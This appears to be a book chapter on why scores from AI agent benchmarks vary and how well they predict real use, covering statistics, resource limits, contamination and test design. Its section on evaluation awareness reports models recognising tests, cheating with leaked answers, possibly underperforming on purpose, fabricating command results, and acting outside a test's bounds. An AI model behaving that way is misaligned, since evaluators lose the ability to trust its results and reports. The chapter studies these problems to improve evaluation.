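A language-model agent can perform differently from run to run even when the environment resets perfectly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, restores the same starting state before every run, but one agent's scores on a 28-point task still ranged from 0 to 19 points.

Part of the reason is that models choose their words partly at random. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* determines how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, which in theory removes the randomness.

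Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures (the one each model's developer recommends, and 0). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 trajectories. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For instance, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a researcher who ran it only once could have reported either score.

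Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread between runs, which was as large or larger in all six pairings of model and harness. Computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on details such as which other requests the server is processing at the same time. A tiny difference is enough to change which of two nearly equally likely tokens ranks first. Temperature 0 also lowered some scores. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler harness.

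Repeated runs of the same task tend to diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. At temperature 0, they first differed at the 56th. For example, Qwen3-32B attempted a task in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

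These models scored between 16% and 64%. An agent that passes 97% of the same tasks has fewer whose result could change between runs, so its score should vary less.

### Seeds in control research

Researchers who trained agents for control tasks had a similar problem in the 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) warned that randomness in the environments and the learning methods made published improvements hard to interpret. In one demonstration from that work, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), one algorithm was trained ten times with ten different seeds, and the results were averaged in two groups of five. The two averages could look like the results of different algorithms. Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

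The usual remedy for variation between training runs is to train with more seeds and report the spread. *Let's Play Again* (2019) adds that a single trained Atari agent also varies from game to game. Repeated runs of a language-model agent measure only this second kind of variation. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can tell whether another training run with a different seed would have produced a model three points better or worse. This doesn't matter when choosing between two finished models, but it weakens any conclusion about which training method is better.

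### Six settings for memory and processors

In CartPole, a slow computer takes longer but reaches the same score. An agent at a command line, however, installs software, compiles programs and runs tests, all of which can fail on a small machine.

Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the machines, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a limit, so it killed any container that exceeded its memory allocation, even briefly. The provider behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

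Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Results for three of the settings were:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, which could be chance |
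| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the test itself became easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so about two points of the gain would remain even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded. Those two points came from approaches that work only on a large machine. One task, `bn-fit-modify`, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a set of large data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others write the mathematics themselves with what Python already includes. The limit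 therefore determines whether the test rewards using few resources or making good use of many, and both are reasonable abilities to test.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, set close enough together that scores at the two don't differ measurably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount meets that condition. Publishing a figure is not enough to make a run repeatable, because systems enforce it differently. For example, *AOS-Bench* (2026) sets and records a memory limit of 8 gigabytes per container but doesn't enforce it.

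The effect of resource limits depends on the benchmark and the model. When Anthropic gave agents five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, scores rose by only 1.54 points. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the memory and time limits of Terminal-Bench 2.0 for 13 models. Scores rose by 5.6 points on average, but by only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.0 and by 11.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored six points below GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and one point above it without them. Much of the difference came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out.

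Some of the apparent difference between harnesses is also due to speed. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the normal time on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4's 20-point advantage from running in Codex instead of Terminus 2 mostly disappeared, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrank from 30 points to 5.

Other conditions are harder to control. Gupta and colleagues found that several containers on one machine share its internet connection, which slows downloads and leaves less time for the task. Anthropic has seen scores fluctuate with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people use them, though it hasn't measured this.

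### Whose fault is a broken run?

Testers disagree about what to do when the computing infrastructure fails during a run. Gupta and colleagues count every such run as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by an outage but keeps those in which the agent itself used up the memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats interrupted runs under the same settings.

If 50 of 100 runs succeed, 44 fail and 6 break down, counting the broken runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%. Leaving them out gives 50/94, or 53.2%, and repeating them gives the same figure on average if they were no harder than the rest. This choice alone changes the score by about three points, as much as the lead of many new models. If breakdowns mostly affect the most demanding tasks, leaving them out also makes the test easier, because hard tasks drop out of the average. Repeating the broken runs avoids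 this if the second attempt can finish.

### How precise is a score?

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of them, and we want to know how it would do on tasks of this kind in general. If the 66 are a random sample of such tasks, and the agent always solves some and never solves the others, the choice of tasks alone gives a 95% margin of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{66}} = \pm 0.12,$$

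or 12 percentage points. To get the margin down to 3 points would take almost 1,100 tasks.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has much smaller margins. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% ± 3.1 and Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8% ± 2.9. These margins reflect only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks, not how much the scores might differ on another 66 tasks.

Most agents are somewhere between always and never on at least some tasks. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of solving task $i$, $V$ the variance of these chances across tasks, and $W$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how unpredictable single attempts are. With $n$ tasks and $m$ attempts at each,

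$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{m}\right).$$

More attempts per task shrink only the term with $W$. The typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified implies a $W$ of about 0.11. If $W$ were the same for 66 tasks with a mean of 50%, $V$ would be 0.14. The margin would then be 12 points with one attempt per task, 10 with five, and 9 with unlimited attempts. After the first few repeats, adding tasks is a better use of money than adding attempts.

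A common error is to treat five attempts at each of 66 tasks as 330 independent results, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Attempts at the same task resemble each other, so they provide less information than attempts at different tasks. *evalci* (2026), a program for such calculations, cites work in which the correct standard error was more than three times the one people usually report.

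None of these formulas corrects for a bias that affects every run. Ten runs under a tight memory limit, for example, give a precise estimate of the score under that limit, but not of the score with more memory.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a lot of this uncertainty cancels out. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores but may hardly change the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends computing the difference task by task instead of comparing two averages.

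Here is an invented result for agents A and B, with one attempt each at 66 tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 26 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 26 |

A solves 36 tasks and B solves 30, a lead of 9.1 points. If we treated the scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, the margin on that lead would be ±17 points. But the 52 tasks on which the agents agree don't help to decide which is better. With $b$ tasks that only A solves and $c$ that only B solves, the standard error of the difference is

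$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{66}\sqrt{14 - \frac{36}{66}} = 0.056,$$

for a margin of ±11 points. That is a third smaller, at no extra cost. A's lead could still be luck, since a fair coin tossed 14 times splits 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. The method gains more when the agents find the same tasks hard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Wang in which paired comparison was several times more powerful.

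Anyone who wants to detect a small difference on a fixed set of tasks also needs repeats. If a score varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\delta$, the number of runs per agent is roughly

$$2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points from the study of 60,000 trajectories, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs add up to 18,000 attempts per agent.

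### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

An average success rate doesn't tell a user whether the agent will do the job every time. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ do. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

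An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 17% chance ($0.8^8$) of succeeding in all eight.

To estimate them from data, run the agent $m$ times on each task and count the $c$ successes. pass^k is then the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, averaged over tasks, and pass@k is one minus the share in which every run failed:

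$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, both runs succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 62%. At least one run succeeds in 44 of the pairs, so pass@2 is 98%.

An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark can have a pass^8 as low as 17%, if it has an 80% chance of solving each task, or as high as 80%, if it always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Actual agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified on average in the R2E-Gym harness. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%.

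When a program can check the answer, as with a computer-checked proof, a user can run the agent several times and keep a success, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A customer who wants to change a flight gets only one attempt, so the agent has to succeed consistently. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to measure this consistency, and found that the best agents of the time had a pass^8 below 25% on its retail tasks.

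### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Fixing an environment makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, so Gym marks the change with a new version number. Rerunning the earlier evaluations costs almost nothing with CartPole, but a single entry on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard can cost over $9,000.

The Terminal-Bench team therefore introduced a rule under which the version number determines what has to happen to old results. For the code-repair folder, it would work like this:

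| Change | New version | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent not to edit the test, or give it more memory | 4.0.0 → 5.0.0 | Rerun the agent |
| Add a hidden check that `add(10, -4)` equals 6 | 4.0.0 → 4.1.0 | Regrade the saved files |
| Correct a spelling mistake in the documentation | 4.0.0 → 4.0.1 | Reuse the score |

The rule applies to each task separately, and the whole benchmark takes the largest change among its tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, software compares the old and new versions to determine which attempts to repeat. Regrading is possible because the agent and the grader have run in separate containers since version 3.0. The harness saves the agent's files at the end of an attempt and copies them to the grader's container. Months later, it can copy the same files to a container with a corrected grader.

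The rule's claim that fixing a software dependency at a particular version leaves old scores valid is doubtful. It holds only if that version behaves like the one earlier agents used. If the dependency has already changed, an old failure may have been caused by behaviour that the fixed version doesn't have.

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, made a rerun necessary. The team removed 8 of the 74 tasks: two that every recent model family always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved defects. It repaired 19 others, or 20 by Snorkel AI's count. It also set resource limits by Anthropic's method, running the tasks with more computing resources than they need and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.

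On version 3.0, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 34.1%. On version 4.0, both score higher and their order reverses, with Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5%. Longer time limits may explain part of Fable 5's larger gain, but so may the repaired tasks or different reasoning settings, and the published scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

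## From test results to behaviour in real use

A firm that reads a test score usually wants to know how the agent would do at the firm's own work. If an agent solves 76% of the tasks in a test of office work, the firm may expect it to handle about 76% of its jobs. To see what that assumes, sort the work into kinds. Let $v_k$ be the share of kind $k$ in the test and $w_k$ its share in the firm, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the agent's success rates on that kind in the test and in the firm. Then

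$$\text{test score} = \sum_k v_k\,p_k, \qquad \text{success in use} = \sum_k w_k\,q_k.$$

Barring coincidence, an agent's test score matches its success rate in real use only if the mix of work is the same and the agent does equally well at each kind of work in both settings. Suppose 90% of a test's tasks are tidy and the agent solves 80% of them, while the other 10% are messy and it solves 40% of those. Its score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If 70% of a firm's jobs are messy and the agent's success rate for each kind stays the same, it succeeds at 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% of them.

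A firm that knows these rates can correct for the mix itself, but not for a kind of job that the test leaves out, because nobody has measured the agent's success rate on it. The correction also fails if $q_k$ differs from $p_k$, for instance because the agent had already seen the test answers or because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The grader's criteria for success must also match the firm's. SWE-bench Verified's criteria didn't match those of the maintainers, who would have rejected about half of the code that passed its tests.

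### The simulator and the machine

Roboticists have the same problem when they train agents in simulation. An agent trained on CartPole learns to balance a pole on a frictionless track, with a motor that responds instantly and sensors that are never wrong. A real cart has friction, a slight delay and a worn hinge, and the agent may fail on it because it relied on conditions that hold only in the simulator. This loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality, or sim-to-real, gap.

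A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws new physical settings at every reset. For the cart, these could be the friction, the motor's delay, and the length and mass of the pole. With $\xi$ for the settings and $P$ for the distribution they come from, the agent learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward} \mid \xi]\,\big]$$

instead of the reward for one fixed $\xi$. The simulator then doesn't have to match the real cart exactly, as long as the agent can treat the real cart as one more variation. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. The training took place entirely in simulations with varying friction, masses and sizes, and the hand could then turn a real block.

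Engineers have to guess the ranges, but they can check some of the guesses. For example, they can measure the friction of the real track and see whether it falls within the simulator's range.

No such check exists for a text environment. A designer can vary file names, the wording of the request, software versions and the order of search results, but it makes little sense to ask whether a company's code lies "between" two test folders. The number of variants isn't much of a guide either. A designer could produce a thousand versions of the code-repair folder by renaming `add` and changing the numbers in its test, and would learn almost nothing from them about how the agent handles a bug report that blames the wrong file.

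A better standard is whether an agent's results on some kinds of variation predict its results on a kind the designer has set aside. The designer might test the agent with renamed files, misleading bug reports, missing documentation and a newer version of Python, and then with a colleague who edits the same file. If the success rate drops sharply in the last case, the first four weren't varied enough to predict it.

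Even an agent that passes every such check may fail on the next one. If it has handled all ten kinds of variation tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of kinds it would fail on is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. This calculation assumes that the ten are a random sample of the variations in real use, which is optimistic because designers test only the variations they think of.

### Tidy tasks

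In the code-repair folder, one short file contains one bug, the test shows where it is, and nobody else is working there. In a company, someone might report the same bug by saying that the totals have looked wrong since Tuesday. The project has three functions that add things up, a colleague is rewriting one of them, and customers would receive incorrect invoices after a bad repair.

METR tried to measure how much the differences between test tasks and real work matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) lists 16 "messiness" factors, such as a new situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time. A task scores one point for each factor that applies. METR's own longer tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

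On one collection of these tasks, agents did worse on the messier ones than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. This trend can't be reliably extended to a research paper with 12 points, because METR had no tasks in that range. A straight line would put the paper's success rate some 70 percentage points below that of an average METR task of the same length, and would soon predict success rates below zero.

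METR found that agents were improving at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so a clean test may still show how fast agents are improving even if it overstates what they can do in an office. However, the result is from early 2025, and it compares fairly clean tasks with slightly messier ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole. It also reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A firm whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 never solved would get very little from it, even if it succeeds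 about half the time across all tasks of that length.

The human times also need to be read with care, because the people METR hired were skilled but new to each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a freelancer or a new employee two hours, and someone who has worked on the project for years might need far less time. Real work also isn't harder than a test in every respect, since an agent in real use may have help that a test lacks, such as old messages to read and a colleague to ask.

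Mistakes in a test usually have no real consequences. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their jobs, and each completed job saves a firm $50. The first agent's failures are all harmless, while one in ten of the second agent's failures deletes something that costs $10,000 to replace. Both get the same score, but the first saves the firm an average of $45 per job and the second loses it $55. A test can distinguish them only if it records damage as well as completion. Even then, a failure that happens once in a hundred jobs will often not appear in a test with 66 tasks.

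### When users set the tasks

Researchers can get less tidy tasks by asking people for them. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose a Windows or Linux desktop, open the programs and files they wanted, and type an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, voted for the better agent and judged whether each had completed the task. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

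The instructions averaged about 17 words. They were vaguer than those in OSWorld and two web benchmarks, and more of them had no single right answer. Users preferred agents that asked them one or two questions over agents that asked none or many. Whether the agent completed the task influenced the votes most. When both agents succeeded, neither speed nor the number of steps made a consistent difference.

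The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" compared with older benchmarks. That phrase is strong for OSWorld, where one or two of the ten possible pairs changed order among the five agents that both tests ranked. Claude Sonnet 4 was first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was last in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above UI-TARS-1.5 with users but below it on OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenAI's Operator may also have swapped places, but the paper's charts are inconsistent about which one users ranked higher.

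The clearest reversal involves CoAct-1, an agent outside those five that can write code and call tools as well as click. It had a reported record score of 60.1% on the corrected version of OSWorld, but users ranked it fifth and judged 41.8% of its attempts correct. Even with only 110 votes, the 95% interval of about 33% to 51% is well below 60%. According to Wang and colleagues, CoAct-1 often wrote code for tasks that needed only a few clicks, and its code could fail with no sign on the screen.

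Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's and ranked the agents within each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others. In the notation above, its $p_k$ was higher for kinds of task with a large $v_k$. That could happen if its developers had used similar tasks to develop it, even if they had never given it an answer.

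The arena still differs from real use. Most of its users were paid to take part, nothing depended on the results, and the researchers removed tasks that didn't suit a graphical interface. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is better evidence about how much a change of tasks can matter than about any current agent.

### What the model has read before

$p_k$ and $q_k$ may also differ because the model's training text included the task, its solution or the manual for the software. Such exposure is called *contamination* when it raises the score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure.

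Knowing how a tool works is usually not contamination, because the knowledge would help as much with a new task of the same kind. An agent that knows pytest's output format will read the failure report in the code-repair folder faster, and it will have the same advantage in any other Python project. Knowing in advance that `calc.py` has a minus sign where it needs a plus is contamination, because it helps only with that folder.

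How well a test score predicts an agent's performance in real use can depend on the code it will work on. A model trained on years of discussion among the developers of Django, a web framework, has learned their naming conventions and what they consider bad style. This expertise is useful to a firm that wants an agent to work on Django. But a test on Django overstates how well the agent would handle a firm's private code, which no model has been trained on. If the training data included the actual fix for a bug in the test, the answer has leaked in either case. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found models that could reproduce such fixes exactly.

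To estimate how much a score owes to leaked answers, a tester can write new tasks that need the same knowledge but have different solutions. If the agent has memorised a share $m$ of the old tasks and solves a share $p$ of the new ones, its score on the old set should be about

$$s = m + (1-m)\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{s-p}{1-p}.$$

An agent that scores 80% on the old tasks and 70% on the new ones would then have memorised about a third of the old set. This share is much larger than the ten-point gap because the agent would have solved most of the memorised tasks anyway.

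The formula works only if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. Kimi K2.6 scored nine points lower on TerminalWorld's new tasks than on Terminal-Bench. Under the formula, that gap implies the model had memorised 22% of Terminal-Bench, but slightly harder new tasks would produce the same gap without any memorisation.

An agent with a web browser can also find a leaked answer during the test. This happened on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. In corrections to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 cases in which a team of agents reached the answer by an unintended route. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also found 11 such cases, but only 5 answers were right on the rerun.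 Finding a leaked answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent couldn't have answered without it, and a tester who can close the leak should rerun the question before marking the answer wrong.

### Recognising a test

Opus 4.6 also recognised BrowseComp as a test, as Anthropic described in a March 2026 post. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of a model cheating by using its knowledge that it is in a test. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, can distort results in other ways. A model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation matters. It might also do poorly on purpose.

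To measure how well models recognise a test, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a working product. A record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Each model's result is its AUROC, the probability that a random record from a test gets a higher score than a random record from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

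The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues summarise an earlier study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, which found values up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two studies used different records, so they don't show how much recognition improved. But agent tests may well be easier to spot than these averages suggest, since fewer than a quarter of the test records in the newer study came from agents.

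These figures describe what a model can recognise when asked, and the question gives it a hint. The wording of the question also affects the answer. GPT-5.4 read records from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval. When asked about their purpose, it almost never said they were meant to measure performance, but when asked where they came from, it identified a benchmark about nine times out of ten. It is hard to say from these answers whether GPT-5.4 "knew" that these were tests.

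Another approach is to count how often a model mentions a test, unprompted, in its written reasoning. In 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs in some tests, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such counts are too low if a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap of this kind in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its conduct, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of its conduct.

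In the same exercises, another model made up the results of the agent's commands. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in under 10%. Newer Claude models broke the rules less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models believed were real. Fable 5.2 cheated much less after one line about a benchmark was added, which gives some reason to doubt that all of the improvement would carry over.

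Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for claims about how an agent behaves than for claims about what it can do. If an agent repairs a program in what it knows to be a test, it has still repaired it, and unless it cheated, it can presumably do so elsewhere. But if it leaves a forbidden folder alone, it may be doing so only because it knows it is being tested. An agent could also fail on purpose and seem less able than it is, but a high score rules that out for the tasks it solved.

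Models also mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions. On average, the models classified sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as tests 41% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini. The agent's writing style explained more of these errors than the users' requests did. A model that becomes careless whenever it suspects a simulation could therefore be careless with real customers. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

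Designers can make a test harder for models to recognise by using real documents, ordinary user messages and working software. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues suggest measuring how recognisable each benchmark is and publishing the figure next to its results. But realism will probably become harder to achieve if each generation of models is better at noticing what a test lacks.

### Tests connected to real systems

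The live internet is the most realistic environment for testing agents that work online. Websites change, search results contain rubbish, and the agent has to find out for itself which services exist, as it does in AgentGym2. No copy has all of these features. But an agent's mistakes on the live internet can affect people who never agreed to take part in the test.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with internet access in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that reached real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm. In later simulations of the episode, telling the model that its target was a real person did not lower the rate of such actions, but a direct order to stop usually worked.

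Internet access was deliberate in that case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Agents can also be given internet access by accident. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which an outside partner testing Claude told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it. Designers therefore can't rely on instructions or the agent's good sense to keep it inside the test. UK AISI concludes that the environment itself has to prevent harm, however the model behaves.

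In the order for two desk lamps, one compromise would be to let the agent browse the real shop while the test software intercepts the order and returns an imitation of the shop's confirmation page. The agent would deal with the real cookie notice and search results, but the shop would receive no order. The software would have to intercept more than the order button, because on a badly built site even opening a link can cancel a subscription or delete a record. The test would also miss whatever the shop would do after a real order, such as writing a day later to say that the lamps are out of stock.

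## How far the comparison with simulated control tasks holds

Researchers tested agents on simulated carts, robots and games for decades before language models could act at all. The argument for applying the methods that work on those control tasks, and the usual ways of interpreting their scores, directly to language-model agents is that both kinds of environment use the same calls, `reset` and `step`, and fit the same mathematical model, the POMDP.

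Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, compares environments for language-model agents with OpenAI Gym and writes that "the analogy is tight". The book gives a complete code-repair environment as an example. It closely resembles the folder with `calc.py`, and both have a faulty `add` function and a limit of 20 steps.

### One interface for Atari and for code

OpenEnv, an open-source framework from the AI company Hugging Face, puts the analogy into practice. Each environment runs in its own container, and other programs connect to it to call `reset`, `step` and `state`. According to Roitman, more than 70 environments already work this way. OpenEnv's *Environments* lists Atari games and a simulated cart and pole alongside a Python sandbox, the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a calendar and a web search environment.

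A session with the Python sandbox looks like this, in an example adapted from Roitman:

```python
result = client.reset()
result = client.step(CodeAction(code="x = 42\nprint(x)"))
print(result.observation.stdout)     # 42
result = client.step(CodeAction(code="print(x + 1)"))
print(result.observation.stdout)     # 43
print(result.reward, result.done)
```

The environments do share the same calls, which saves programmers a lot of work because a training program can collect episodes from a game and a coding task in the same way. But they share little else. Each environment defines its own action and observation types, so an agent written for Atari needs new code before it can send a `CodeAction`. In the version Roitman describes, `step` also returns a single `done` flag, as the original Gym did, so a program needs other information to determine whether the agent finished or ran out of time.

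The catalogue also includes Reasoning Gym, whose tasks last a single step. `reset` returns a question, `step` takes the answer, and the episode ends. If the interface suits an ordinary exam question like this as well as it suits balancing a pole on a cart, a shared interface is weak evidence that two tests are alike.

### Why everything fits the model

A POMDP needs a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. There is a recipe for building one out of any interaction whatever, which is to let the state $s_t$ be the entire history $h_t$ of observations, actions and rewards. The next state is then the same history with one more action and its results added, and its probability is

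$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The Markov assumption holds automatically because the state includes the entire past. This definition of the state works equally well for repairing a program and for a job interview.

The drawback of treating the history as the state is that a history only grows. An agent never returns to an earlier state, and two episodes share a state only if everything in them has been identical so far. In CartPole, many different sequences of pushes lead to nearly the same four-number state, so an agent can reuse what it learns there. This compression makes the formal model valuable for control tasks, but a task can be described as a POMDP without having it.

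Li, Jin and colleagues model environments for language-model agents as a POMDP in the same passage that distinguishes them from older simulators. Luo and colleagues define actions and environments more broadly, so that almost any activity would qualify. They count as an action anything an agent can use to influence what happens later, and they allow an environment that is "implicitly defined within the agent itself".

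### What else has to be true

Some methods carry over because they need only `reset` and `step`. Anyone who can repeat an episode can average the results, calculate a margin of error and compare two agents on the same tasks. Roitman recommends that software teams run an agent 10 to 50 times and require a minimum success rate, which should be 100% for safety-critical tasks. The statistics and their limits are the same as for CartPole. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

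Interpreting scores from both kinds of task in the same way requires further assumptions. When an agent scores 490 out of 500 in CartPole, we conclude that it has learned to balance a pole almost perfectly. We can draw that conclusion because CartPole's designer can write down every state and action, the reward defines the goal, the agent started with no knowledge of poles, and the simulation pauses while the agent decides.

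Two more invented examples help show how often these conditions hold. In one, an imitation email service contains a dozen messages, and the agent has to tell a customer when their two desk lamps will arrive. In the other, the agent has to use the open web to write a report on whether a city should buy electric buses.

| | CartPole | Code repair | Imitation email | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
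| Can the designer write down the states and actions? | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Does the reward define the goal? | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Does the agent start without knowledge? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the world wait? | Yes | Yes, except the clock | Yes | No |

"Write down" here means describe completely, because listing every state is impossible even for an Atari game. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which allows $2^{1024}$ combinations. But those bytes hold nearly all of a game's current state, and the emulator's rules determine what follows from each combination.

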